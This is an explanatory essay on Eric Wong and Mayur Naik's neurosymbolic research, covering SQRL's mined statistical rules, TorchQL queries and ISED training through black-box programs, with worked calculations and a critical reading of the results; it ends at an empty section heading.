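# Eric Wong and Mayur Naik's research on statistical rules and neural programs

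## The collaboration and what it tries to make checkable

Eric Wong and Mayur Naik are computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania. Since 2023, they and their students have published a series of papers on neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with rules and programs that people can read. A neural network stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them what the network will do with a new photograph. A doctor or an engineer can read a rule or a short program, disagree with it and change it. Wong, Naik and their students are trying to bring some of that readability to systems that still need a neural network to process images and text.

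### The people and the papers

Wong works in machine learning. His 2020 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University was on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network get them wrong. Wong (2025), in *Curriculum Vitae*, claims the first defences with a mathematical guarantee against such alterations. After two years at MIT, he joined Penn in 2022.

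Mayur Naik's background is in program analysis, the area of programming languages research concerned with writing software that finds faults in other software. His CV starts with work on Java bugs in which two parts of a program access the same memory at the same time. Some of his later analyses use Datalog, a small logic language in which a programmer writes facts and rules for deriving more facts. Scallop, the neurosymbolic language that Naik's group has developed since 2021, also uses Datalog. Its main developer, Li, describes the aim in *Research Statement* as bridging "the gap between symbolic reasoning and neural learning".

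Students led the joint papers. Aaditya Naik, whom Mayur Naik advises, led the 2023 work on rules. Alaia Solko-Breslin and Seewon Choi are the first two authors of the 2024 paper on training through programs, and Adam Stein, whom Wong and Mayur Naik advise together, led most of what followed. The main joint papers are these:

- 2023, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML): Naik, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?*, present SQRL, a system that mines rules from training data and counts how often a model breaks them.
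- 2024, also at ICML: *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, led by Stein, and *DISCRET*, on explaining estimates of how well a medical treatment works.
- October 2024: *TorchQL*, a programming framework for stating conditions that a model's data and predictions ought to meet.
- December 2024, at the NeurIPS conference: Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs*, present ISED, an algorithm for training a network through a program that nobody can differentiate.
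- May 2025: Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, argue that much of this training is no longer worth doing.
- 2025, at ICML: Naik, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Dolphin*, speed up neurosymbolic training by splitting the work between a computer's ordinary processor and its graphics processor.
- 2025, at NeurIPS: Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon an Input*, have a language model write a fresh program for each question.

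*CTSketch* (Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2025) belongs to the same line of work, although Naik is not an author. It extends neurosymbolic training to tasks with more than a thousand inputs. The other authors are Wong and Rajeev Alur, a Penn colleague who also worked on ISED.

The funding changed between the first paper and the later ones. The SQRL paper acknowledges only two grants from the US National Science Foundation, both held by Mayur Naik for research on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. The ISED paper and the 2025 position paper also acknowledge an award from ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, and a gift from Amazon's cloud division to ASSET, Penn Engineering's centre for trustworthy AI. The ARPA-H award, under a programme called Safe and Explainable AI, provides $6.85 million over four years for research on supporting clinical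 decisions. Alur leads it, with Wong and Naik among the co-investigators. The sixteen benchmark tasks in the ISED paper involve handwritten digits and formulas, leaves, rooms and Sudoku, and none is clinical. The SQRL paper did use patient records, although it had no health funding.

### Why rules and programs should help

Wong and Naik describe their aims in slightly different words. Wong's CV opens with the question of how anyone can be certain that a deep network behaves as its makers intended. Soon after he joined Penn CIS, he told the department in an interview that his interests included "verifying safety properties of an AI-system" and debugging the data, models and algorithms behind it. He expected a "perfect storm" to eventually cause a catastrophic accident with some deployed system. His group, Brachio Lab, writes on its website about making machine learning reliable and explainable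 "in a verifiable or provable way". Naik's stated aims are more those of an engineer. He wants to make AI applications more reliable, interpretable, efficient and easier to build.

Alur and Naik (2025) make the case for symbols most plainly in an October 2025 research proposal, *Neurosymbolic Systems for Trustworthy AI*. They observe that the best models still fail on simple problems, and they doubt that more data and bigger models will guarantee reliability. They expect that building logical reasoning into the system would cut errors, reduce the data needed and leave "explicit symbolic artifacts for analysis and verification". A proposal doesn't have to demonstrate these benefits, so the evidence for them must come from the experiments in the papers.

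The papers give two rather different reasons. Naik and colleagues start from a problem with accuracy, the usual measure of a model. Because accuracy is an average, an understandable slip and an absurd mistake count equally, and a model with lower accuracy can make more coherent predictions than one with higher accuracy. Rules can pick out the absurd mistakes, but experts cannot write enough of them by hand and may not agree on them, so SQRL derives its rules from data.

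In the position paper, Stein and colleagues argue that programs make computation more reliable. A program performs a step such as evaluating a formula or working out a family relationship exactly, while a network can only approximate it. A person can also trace the source of a wrong answer by inspecting the symbols that went into the program. This seems right, but exact computation on a misread digit still gives a wrong total. Reliability therefore still depends on whether the network reads its input correctly, which the argument doesn't address.

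In the talk *Learning Symbols for Trustworthy AI*, Alur (2025) uses the example of predicting from a hospital patient's record whether sepsis will develop. One slide reads "Seek not just the answer, but also why." Physicians have a practical need for reasons, since they have to decide whether to act on the prediction.

Most of this work is about reliability and interpretability in the ordinary engineering sense, and the SQRL and ISED papers do not describe it as AI alignment research. Wong is interested in alignment, however. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, Wong asks how anyone could monitor an AI system more capable than its monitors, but does not mention rules or neural programs. The collaboration's more recent paper, *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues), is explicitly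 about safety, but it is a separate project on auditing the logs of AI agents.

### How a network learns, and why a program gets in the way

A network that classifies pictures of handwritten digits outputs ten probabilities for each picture, one for each label from 0 to 9, which add up to 1. During training, a formula called the loss turns these probabilities into a single number that is small when the output is good. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

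The network computes its probabilities from adjustable numbers called parameters. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter: how fast the loss rises or falls when that parameter moves a little and the others stay put. Training shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss,

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ,

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. Then it does the same with the next examples, many thousands of times. The whole procedure needs slopes that carry information.

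Suppose the network reads two digits from images and a program adds them. Each training example is a pair of images labelled only with the total of their digits. Neurosymbolic training means teaching the network to read individual digits using these totals. The obvious way to connect the network to the program is to take the most likely digit for each image, pass both to a line of Python that returns a + b, and compare the result with the correct total.

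That arrangement yields no useful gradient. If the network gives "1" a probability of 0.60 for the first image and a small change in a parameter makes it 0.61, the most likely digit is still 1 and the total does not change, so the slope is zero. At the point where another digit overtakes "1", the total jumps and the slope does not exist. The problem arises before the addition, when a spread of probabilities is reduced to a single digit. Some programs add a second obstacle. If the program is a call to GPT-4 over the internet, as in one case in the ISED paper, the training code has no access to its internal workings.

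The way round is to compute a probability for each possible total. DebugML, the blog of Wong's lab, works through a small version in which digits run only from 0 to 2. For the first image the network gives the digits 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. For the second image it gives 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The correct total is 3, which can arise as 1 + 2 or as 2 + 1, so

P(total = 3) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

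This expression contains only sums and products, so it changes smoothly with the network's probabilities. Its slope with respect to "the first digit is 1" is 0.7, the probability that the second digit is 2, while its slope with respect to "the first digit is 2" is only 0.1. Training therefore pushes the network mainly towards classifying the first image as a 1, which happens to be correct, although nobody supplied that label. Other examples are less ambiguous, such as a total of 0, which can only come from two zeros.

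DeepProbLog and Scallop automate this calculation for programs written in a logic language. DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language, and Scallop extends Datalog. In Scallop, the addition program is a single rule, which in English is "the total is a + b if the first digit is a and the second is b". From such rules, the systems derive which combinations of symbols lead to which answer and turn them into formulas like the one above, exactly or approximately. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report that, with 5,000 training examples, DeepProbLog reached 95.1% accuracy on two-digit addition and Scallop reached 91.2%.

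The drawback is that programmers have to write everything in logic. To evaluate handwritten arithmetic in Scallop, they have to write rules for splitting a formula into symbols, parsing it and computing the result, while in Python they can call one built-in function. Neither Scallop nor DeepProbLog can accommodate a call to GPT-4. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from 100 for two digits to 10,000 for four, and DeepProbLog ran out of time when adding four digits. These limits motivated ISED, which only needs to run the program on sample inputs.

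### Three things a person might check

"Checkable" can mean several things in this literature, and the differences matter for what a user is entitled to believe.

People can check a model's output against a rule. The SQRL paper opens with a street scene in which EfficientPS, a leading vision model, has drawn a box across the entire frame and labelled it a car. A rule mined from another set of driving images puts the aspect ratio of a car's box between 0.07 and 2.77. Anyone can check a new box against those bounds without inspecting the network or knowing the right answer for that image. The check takes little computation and catches nonsensical boxes, but a plausibly shaped box drawn around a hedge would pass.

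One can instead check the symbols and the program that led to an answer. In the ISED paper's leaf task, a network predicts the margin, shape and texture of a leaf from a photograph, and a decision tree then names the species. If the network predicts a serrate (saw-toothed) margin, the decision tree returns basil. A botanist can dispute the decision tree's rule, or can look at the photograph and see that the edge is smooth. A network that went straight from photograph to "basil" would give the botanist no intermediate steps to check. Someone still has to check the predicted features, because a correct species name doesn't prove that the network identified them correctly. The group later documented this weakness in its own field.

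A certificate is a much stronger thing. It is a mathematical proof that a model's output has some property for every input in a stated set. For an image classifier f and an image x, the set S might contain every image that differs from x by at most a fixed small amount in each pixel, and the certificate would establish that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S.

Testing a million altered images without finding a failure does not establish this, since the next one might fail. Wong's work on robustness offers certificates of this kind. He has also applied the idea outside image recognition. At the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, he built a neural network that stands in for a physical sensor in a truck engine's fuel injection system, and verified its worst-case error under conservative estimates of sensor noise. A certificate's usefulness depends on the set it covers, because it gives no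 protection for inputs outside that set.

The papers with Naik offer rules and readable symbols, but they do not certify a network's answers. An SQRL rule is typically constructed to hold for 98% of the training data, but a model can still violate it. In the program-per-question paper, Stein and colleagues write that running a program enforces "precise, verifiable computation", but this applies only to what the program does with its symbols, not to the language model that extracted those symbols or wrote the program. CTSketch comes closest to offering a proof. In it, Choi and colleagues analyse the maximum error of their method, but this is the error in approximating the program's output, so it does not limit how badly the network can misread an image.

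## Rules mined from data, and models that break them

Naik and colleagues derived the rule that EfficientPS's street-wide "car" breaks from the cars marked in KITTI, a collection of driving images. They divided the height of each car's box by its width and discarded the lowest 1% and the highest 1% of the results, which left a lower bound of 0.07. This bound is generous, since a box has to be more than fourteen times as wide as it is high to fall below it. According to DebugML, the box in the street scene is below the bound.

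In general, let X be a data point and φ(X) a statistic, meaning any number that someone can compute from it. A statistical quantile rule is a pair of bounds a and b for which

P(a ≤ φ(X) ≤ b) = 1 − δ.

Here δ is the share of the data that may be exceptions, usually 0.02. Nobody has to check whether such a rule is correct, because the bounds fit the training data by construction. But the rule can still be useless if the bounds are so loose that hardly any prediction breaks them.

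X can be a single box or a batch of several thousand patients, with φ an average or another summary of the batch. The statistic can also involve logic, such as the formula ψ, "if the patient smokes, the patient has heart disease". This formula fails for many patients, but the F1 score measures how well it fits a batch. The score, from 0 to 1, combines how often the formula is right when it applies with how many of the heart disease cases it covers. The logic form of the rule, a ≤ φ(ψ(X)) ≤ b, bounds that score. In the neural form, a ≤ φ(f(X)) ≤ b, a network f first extracts something measurable, such as the boxes in an image or the likely topic of a sentence.

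### From a schema to a set of rules

A person still has to write a schema, which lists the labels and statistics of interest, the shape of the rules, the batch size and the share of the data that each rule must cover. SQRL then enumerates every combination.

For driving images, the schema had seven kinds of object and six statistics: a box's aspect ratio, width, height and area, the horizontal position of its centre and the vertical position of its bottom edge. Each statistic gives one rule per kind of object, and so does each ordered pair of statistics. For example, SQRL sorts cars into four groups by aspect ratio and sets separate bounds on width within each group. That makes 6 + 30 = 36 rules per kind of object, or 252 in all. These start as abstract rules with the bounds left blank, and SQRL fills them in from the training data.

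When there is separate validation data, SQRL recomputes each rule's bounds on it and compares the two intervals using the Jaccard index, which is the length of their overlap divided by the total length they cover together. Suppose the training data gave 0.35 to 0.57 and the validation data gave 0.37 to 0.60. The overlap is 0.20 and the combined length 0.25, so the index is 0.8. SQRL keeps a rule only if its index is above a chosen threshold. In the heart disease task, this reduced 292,129 rules to 400. The object detection task had no validation set, so SQRL kept all 252 rules. The filter removes rules whose bounds shift from one sample of data to another, but it doesn't remove silly rules with stable bounds.

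### Adapting a model to the rules

Counting violations only requires the model's predictions. To reduce them, Naik and colleagues turn each rule into a loss, which is zero inside the bounds and otherwise

min{(a − φ(X)) · (b − φ(X)), 1}.

One of their example rules limits the aspect ratio of a person's box to between 0.35 and 0.57. (For a standing person, this must be width over height, the reverse of the car rule.) If the model predicts a box with a ratio of 0.70, the loss is (0.35 − 0.70) × (0.57 − 0.70) = 0.0455. The loss rises with the ratio at that point (slope 0.48), so a training step makes the box narrower.

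The cap at 1 keeps extreme values from dominating, but a violation that reaches it doesn't change the network, because a constant has no slope. One rule limits a car's width to 614 pixels, and a car only six pixels wider would already be far past the cap. Presumably the code rescales pixel measurements first, since adaptation did reduce violations in object detection.

SQRL adapts the model after training, using test inputs without labels. It draws a random batch of them, averages the loss over all the rules and adjusts the model to lower that average. It changes only the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing between a network's other layers to a standard average and spread. Naik and colleagues also tried adjusting the whole network. On the heart disease task, this cut AUC from 80.12 to 71.17 and also removed fewer violations. (AUC is the chance, in per cent, that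 the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.) On the two image tasks they tried, the choice made little difference.

The restriction to these layers may have its own drawbacks. In *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2026) argue that closely related methods, which update the layers' averages and spreads, often miss complex patterns in a network's internal activity.

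### Results on five tasks

The results date from 2023, and the models were released between 2016 and 2023. In the table, mAP (mean average precision) is a standard detection score out of 100, and "error" is mean squared error, for which lower is better. The last column gives the best result from methods that adapt the same model without rules, for instance by making its predictions more confident or training it on its own predictions.

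| Task | Model | Rules | Violations | Reduction | Performance before and after | Best without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease from patient records | FT-Transformer | 400 | 26,083 | 38.1% | AUC 80.10 → 80.12 | 80.10 |
| Image classification | ResNet-34 | 340 | 7,716 | 22.2% | accuracy 80.47% → 80.51% | 80.51% |
| Object detection on rainy streets | EfficientPS | 252 | 8,108 | 31.4% | mAP 25.49 → 27.01 | 25.70 |
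| Filling gaps in intensive-care records | SAITS | 35 | 157,772 | 68.7% | error 7.7 → 5.2 (×10⁻³) | 5.6 |
| Sentiment of financial news | FinBERT | 158 | 578 | 15.7% | accuracy 84.02% → 86.08% | 86.08% |

The paper's headline figure is a 32% fall in error on the intensive-care records. A rival method achieved most of that gain without rules, reaching an error of 5.6. It removed only 12.7% of the violations, so a model can become much more accurate while still breaking most of the same rules. SQRL's clearest advantage was on rainy streets, at 27.01 against 25.70. Sentiment accuracy rose by two points, but two rule-free methods did equally well, and performance barely changed on the other two tasks.

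Rainy streets also gave adaptation its best results of the three sets of driving images. On KITTI, where the rules came from, adaptation removed 0.1% of violations and raised mAP from 44.23 to 44.27, while a rule-free method reached 44.84. On Cityscapes, a second collection of street scenes, adaptation removed 6.1% of violations in ordinary weather and again scored slightly lower than a rule-free method.

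I would therefore put little weight on the "reduction" column.

SQRL adapts a model to minimise rule violations, and Naik and colleagues then evaluate it by counting violations of the same rules, which the rival methods never use. SQRL also ran for up to 60 passes over the data, while the others ran for only a few because their default settings are short to avoid overfitting, which longer runs can cause. A harder test would count only violations of rules left out of the adaptation.

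### What a violation shows

A perfect detector would break these rules too, because each one excludes 2% of correct data. Each box is checked against 36 rules, so a correct box drawn from the training distribution would break 36 × 0.02 = 0.72 of them on average. This is a rough calculation that is not in the paper.

EfficientPS broke 7.8 rules per image on KITTI, with 1,561 violations in total. *EfficientPS* (2020) describes a validation set of 200 images. Eleven correctly boxed objects in an image would produce about as many violations as the model averaged, and a busy street can easily contain eleven cars and pedestrians. The model's violations could therefore be mostly harmless exceptions, or they could include serious mistakes. Counting violations in the human annotations of the same images would have helped to separate the two.

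The models appear to do much worse on the batch tasks. The heart disease model broke 389 of 400 rules per batch and the image classifier broke 43 of 340, while the 2% rate predicts about 8 and 7. There is a fairly harmless explanation for at least part of the gap. Suppose 70% of the patients in some group have heart disease. A classifier that always picks the likelier label will diagnose the whole group with it, so a formula linking the group to heart disease will fit the predictions better than it fits the true diagnoses. With 4,096 patients in a batch, the F1 score varies little by chance, so the bounds are narrow and a small systematic difference can break nearly every rule. This would also explain how adaptation could remove 38% of the violations without changing AUC.

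The intensive-care records give stronger evidence of real mistakes. Each patient has 35 measurements over 48 hours, or 1,680 values at most, and SAITS broke the bounds about 197 times per patient. That is at least 11.7% of the values, nearly six times the expected 2%. The rules are also easy to interpret. For example, SQRL recovered from the data the accepted range of 3 to 15 for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to grade consciousness, and one violation was an imputed score above 15.

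For object detection, Naik and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to predict a detector's mistakes from the rules each prediction broke, and used the classifier's weights to identify the rules most useful for predicting errors. One rule for pedestrians relates the size of a person's box to its vertical position, which makes sense because people further away look smaller and appear nearer the horizon. Of the predictions that broke this rule, 92% were errors. This is only one rule, though, and the 92% would be more informative alongside the error rate for all predicted pedestrians.

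In the other example, a box covers almost two people. The standard metric accepts a box if its label is right and its overlap with the true box is more than about half of the total area the two boxes cover. This box passed, but it was too wide for its height and so broke a rule on the aspect ratio of pedestrians. SQRL is meant to find faults like this that the standard metric misses.

### Rules that depend on the camera

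Some rules may capture coincidences in the training data. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that SQRL picks up a coincidence only if it holds for 98% of the data. For example, dogs often appear outdoors in photographs, but less than 98% of the time, so SQRL would not produce a rule that dogs are outdoors.

That works for a fixed property such as "outdoors", but not for a number whose bounds SQRL sets itself, because some interval will always contain 98% of the values. Pedestrians in KITTI appear within a certain band of the image partly because of where the camera sat on the car. Raising or tilting the camera will move correct boxes out of that band.

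This affects most of the rules for driving. Of the 36 rules for each kind of object, 20 involve a position in the image, and another 15 involve a size in pixels, which changes with the lens and the resolution. The remaining rule, the plain aspect-ratio rule, involves neither.

The results fit this worry. EfficientPS averaged 7.8 violations per image on KITTI and 15.3 on Cityscapes, although its mAP was higher on Cityscapes (56.15 against 44.23). Heavy rain then cut mAP to 25.49 but raised violations only to 16.2. Cityscapes images may contain more objects, which would also raise the count. Either way, the number of violations is a poor guide to how well the detector works on a new set of images. Naik and colleagues offer a narrower and safe reading of the increase, as a loss of consistency with the training data.

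The sentiment rules raise a different doubt. One of them labels a sentence neutral if another model puts the likelihood that it concerns fitness and health between 0.0204 and 0.0234, and the likelihood that it concerns news between 0.0387 and 0.1408. The rule corrected FinBERT on a sentence about a Finnish online shop, but it is hard to see why it should have. The paper's first version was titled *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Common Sense?*, and dropping "common sense" from the published title was probably wise.

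### Constraints that engineers write

An engineer who already knows what should never happen can state it directly. *TorchQL* (Naik, Stein and colleagues, 2024) presents a query language for this purpose. Its authors are Adam Stein and the four researchers behind SQRL. A query combines eight operations on tables, such as joining and filtering, with any Python functions the engineer supplies. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* had already proposed that developers write checks on a model's output, for instance that an object should not change class from one video frame to the next.

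In the TorchQL paper's main example, a vision model called OneFormer detects a pedestrian in two consecutive frames and misses them in the third. A first query, for frames with any pedestrian, returned 4,591 of 15,000 frames. Requiring a change in the number of pedestrians between frames reduced this to 3,638. Matching individual people across three frames, and requiring them to start near the centre, left 627.

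A broader version covered every kind of object. Where human labels were available, 71 of the 113 frames it selected contained a real miss (63% precision). But it found only 5% of the model's mistakes. Another query, for vehicles moving implausibly fast, was right every time but found just 3% of the mistakes. An engineer can learn a lot about one kind of failure from such a query, but an empty result would be very weak evidence that the model is sound.

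TorchQL's advantage is mostly convenience. On the query about disappearing objects, it took 45 seconds and carefully optimised Python took 43, but the TorchQL version was shorter, at 113 tokens (units of code) against 183. Pandas, a common data-analysis library, hit the ten-minute time limit, so TorchQL was at least 13 times as fast. Seven of the ten users in a study completed the hardest task, finding a wildlife classifier's mistakes without using the correct labels. Their queries averaged 88% precision and 71% recall, close to the authors' own 91% and 78%. *Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed similar declared constraints for data systems built on language models.

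SQRL itself has led to less follow-up work. TorchQL uses its percentile method to set a threshold for suspicious jumps in patients' lab values, and *TabLog* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts models for tabular data with its own logic rules. Nobody appears to have published a detailed criticism of SQRL or a test of it on a 2025 or 2026 model.

Several newer projects learn rules from mistakes instead of from correct data. Syracuse University's *Error Detection Rules* lists applications to movement tracking, image labels arranged in hierarchies and spikes in metal prices. In *ANCHOR-RE* (2026), a language model processes cases where a biomedical system reported a nonexistent relation, and writes questions to screen later predictions. It also revises questions that would reject correct predictions. This guards against false alarms, which SQRL's 2% allowance makes inevitable. *Data Quality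 Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026) applies much the same idea to database errors.

Language models can also write the constraints themselves, which brings back the problem of bad rules. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) compares treating such constraints as absolute with using them only as a penalty during training. A wrong constraint can make the correct answer impossible if it is absolute, whereas as a penalty it biases the model but still allows the correct answer. SQRL's adaptation also uses a penalty, so a rule that depends on KITTI's camera can shift a correct box away from its proper position but doesn't rule that position out.

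## Training a network through a program that cannot be differentiated

SQRL's rules adjust a network that someone has already trained. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead use a program to train a network whose parameters start out random. As in the digit sums described earlier, each training example pairs a raw input x with only a final answer y. The program P stays fixed, and training adjusts the parameters θ of the network M to reduce the loss

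L(P(M_θ(x)), y).

P can be anything a computer can run, including a Python function, a decision tree or a request to GPT-4. The programmer declares what kinds of values go in and come out (for instance, a list of up to seven symbols in and a decimal number out), and ISED needs no other information about the program.

### Infer, sample, estimate, descend

Solko-Breslin and colleagues explain the algorithm with the same small addition problem that DebugML uses, in which the two images show a 1 and a 2.

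The "infer" step again gives the digits 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of [0.1, 0.6, 0.3] for the first image and [0.2, 0.1, 0.7] for the second.

In the "sample" step, ISED draws pairs of digits at random according to these probabilities and runs the program on each pair. If it draws (1, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1), the program returns 3, 1 and 3. These results give ISED a partial summary of the program, made of rules such as "if the digits are 1 and 2, the total is 3".

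In the "estimate" step, it multiplies the probabilities within each draw and adds up the draws that gave the same answer:

score(3) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

score(1) = 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

The totals 0, 2 and 4 score zero because no draw produced them. The score for 3 equals its exact probability because the draws happened to include both ways of making 3. The score for 1 is slightly too low because ISED never drew (0, 1). Like the exact probabilities, both scores have slopes that training can use, although the program has none.

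To finish the "estimate" step, ISED rescales the scores so that their squares add up to 1, which gives 0.97 for a total of 3 and 0.26 for a total of 1. The loss compares these with a target of 1 for the correct total and 0 for every other total. The "descend" step is an ordinary gradient step that lowers this loss. The appendix stops at the loss, but the gradients can be calculated from it. The step correctly moves probability from 0 to 2 for the second image, but it also wrongly pushes probability from 1 towards 2 for the first image, about fifteen times more weakly. This error arises because the rescaling preserves only the ratio between the two scores, and the digit 1 contributes to both.

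In most of the experiments, ISED makes 100 draws per example and counts every repeat. A combination with probability p therefore appears about 100p times and adds p each time, so its weight is roughly proportional to p². Here (1, 2) is 14 times as likely as (2, 1) but gets about 196 times the weight. That should speed up learning once the network is roughly right, though it might entrench an early mistake.

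For handwritten formulas, ISED scores each draw by its smallest symbol probability instead of the product, and combines draws by taking the largest score instead of the sum. Suppose the formula is 1 + 2 and ISED draws 7 + 2, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8 for the three symbols. The program returns 9, which is wrong. The draw's score is 0.3, the probability of the 7, so ISED penalises only that symbol, which the network misread.

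### Why REINFORCE needs more draws

REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, can also train a network through a black-box program. It gives each draw a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and tries to increase the average of reward times log probability. With the same three draws, that average is

⅓ × [1 × (ln 0.6 + ln 0.7) + 0 × (ln 0.6 + ln 0.2) + 1 × (ln 0.3 + ln 0.1)] = −1.46.

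Solko-Breslin and colleagues call this a weaker learning signal for two reasons. The wrong draw no longer contributes, so nothing discourages the network from reading the second image as a 0. The logarithms also turn products into sums, so the result doesn't depend on which digits occurred together. If the correct pairs had been (1, 1) and (2, 2), the same four logarithms would have been added, and the result would still be −1.46. But ISED's score would have changed from 0.45 to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.27.

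The slopes make the difference clearer. REINFORCE gives the two correct draws equal credit, and it pushes hardest on digits to which the network assigns low probability. Together, these three draws push the network towards the swapped reading, 2 and then 1. This is partly bad luck, because the pair (2, 1) comes up in only 3% of draws and (1, 2) in 42%. On average, REINFORCE does push the right way. But it may need many draws to get close to that average, which is a drawback when each draw requires running a program.

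Two newer methods try to avoid this problem. For each draw, IndeCateR tries every alternative for one digit while holding the others fixed, which provably makes the estimate less noisy. A-NeSI trains an additional network to approximate the program, then computes gradients through that network.

### Leaves and rooms

Two of the sixteen benchmark tasks involve calls to GPT-4.

In the leaf task, the network predicts one of six margins, one of five shapes and one of four textures, and the program maps these features to one of eleven species. One version of the program is a decision tree, and the other sends the three features to GPT-4. The training set has 330 images.

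In the room task, an existing object detector, YOLOv8, finds up to ten objects in a photograph, and a small trainable network labels them. GPT-4 then receives the list of labels and picks the most likely of nine room types, such as kitchen, office or basement. The training set has 830 images.

The leaf program has only 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible inputs, so it need not remain a black box. Someone could give GPT-4 every input in advance, store the answers in a table and calculate exact probabilities from it. Sampling is much more useful for the rooms, where there are far too many possible lists to enumerate.

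### The scores, and how the rivals' scores changed

These 2024 results are averaged over ten runs. For REINFORCE and IndeCateR, the table gives the scores from the first preprint and the NeurIPS paper, in that order.

| Task (accuracy, %) | ISED | A-NeSI | REINFORCE | IndeCateR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 80.34 | 96.66 | 74.46 → 74.46 | 95.70 → 96.48 |
| Sum of four digits | 94.10 | 78.10 | 13.84 → 13.84 | 13.02 → 92.58 |
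| Handwritten formulas | 97.34 | 3.13 | 18.59 → 88.27 | 15.14 → 95.08 |
| Leaves, decision tree | 82.32 | 78.82 | 23.60 → 40.24 | 40.38 → 78.71 |
| Leaves, GPT-4 | 79.95 | 72.40 | 34.02 → 53.84 | 52.67 → 69.16 |
| Rooms, GPT-4 | 68.59 | 61.46 | 47.07 → 12.17 | 12.28 → 12.72 |

In both versions of the paper, ISED came first on 8 of the 16 tasks, but the margins changed. In the first preprint by Solko-Breslin and colleagues, ISED beat IndeCateR by 81 points on four-digit sums and 82 points on formulas. In the published paper, it leads by 1.5 and 2.3 points because IndeCateR's scores are much higher. By contrast, REINFORCE's score on rooms fell from 47% to 12%. The published text now describes IndeCateR, fairly, as similar to ISED on most tasks.

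The test sets for the two GPT-4 tasks are also small, with 110 leaves and 92 rooms, so one leaf changes accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and one room by 1.1. With the decision tree, ISED's lead over Scallop, which scored 81.13%, is about one leaf. On rooms, ISED leads A-NeSI by six or seven photographs, but A-NeSI's score had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs. ISED does have a real advantage on rooms over IndeCateR, the method most similar to it, which scored 12.72%, barely better than guessing among nine types.

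Solko-Breslin and colleagues also compare ISED with networks that go straight from image to answer. ISED scored 3.82 points higher on leaves, or about four images, and 31.42 points higher on rooms. I don't think the second gap is much evidence about the value of programs. ISED's version started from YOLOv8, which others had already trained to detect objects, while the other network was a plain seven-layer one. A fairer comparison would have been with a room classifier built on top of the same detector.

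Oddly, ISED did worse on sums of two digits than on longer sums. It averaged 80.34% on two digits, with a standard deviation of 16 points, but about 95% on three and 94% on four. Perhaps some runs settled on a wrong reading of the digits early and never corrected it, which the p² weighting would encourage. When Choi and colleagues trained ISED on 30,000 pairs instead of 5,000, it improved to 91.4% with a standard deviation of 9.1, still below the five other methods they tried, which all scored between 96.9% and 98.4%.

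The paper's claim to data efficiency rests mainly on a comparison with A-NeSI. With 5,000 training examples of four-digit sums, ISED reached 94.10% accuracy after ten passes through the data, while A-NeSI reached 49.51% after 23. A-NeSI's developers had used 15,000 examples for this task, three times as many.

### Sixteen digits

ISED is also supposed to need fewer runs of the program. On sums of eight digits with 80 draws per example, it reached 87.28% accuracy and IndeCateR only 5.36%. With 800 draws, IndeCateR was slightly ahead, at 89.60% to 87.72%. These figures are identical in the first preprint and the published paper, even though IndeCateR's other scores rose by up to 80 points between the two versions. It would be worth rerunning the experiments before relying on the comparison.

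The main limit that Solko-Breslin and colleagues report is the number of inputs. ISED scored 86.72% on sums of twelve digits, but on sixteen digits with 1,600 draws it scored 8.13%, while IndeCateR+, a variant that samples differently, scored 83.52%. Sixteen digits have 10¹⁶ possible readings. Many random draws will reach the correct total by chance, and a correct total gives very little information about any one digit.

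Choi and colleagues later reported 73.50% for ISED on the same task, also with 1,600 draws. The two papers share their first two authors, but neither explains the difference. The 2024 runs used a smaller network and a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.001, while the later runs used a larger network, LeNet, and learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005. Steps ten or twenty times smaller could easily raise the accuracy of a run that had been unstable.

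But the learning rate may not explain all of the improvement, because plain IndeCateR also improved, from 5.16% to 83.01%. Its learning rates were 0.001 and 0.0005, so they had changed much less, but it had the new network and trained for 300 passes instead of 100. Only runs that change one setting at a time could separate these causes. I suspect that ISED collapsed at sixteen digits mostly because of how it was tuned, and that its real limit is at a somewhat larger number of digits. Choi and colleagues got 1.50% from ISED on 64 digits.

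### Dolphin and CTSketch

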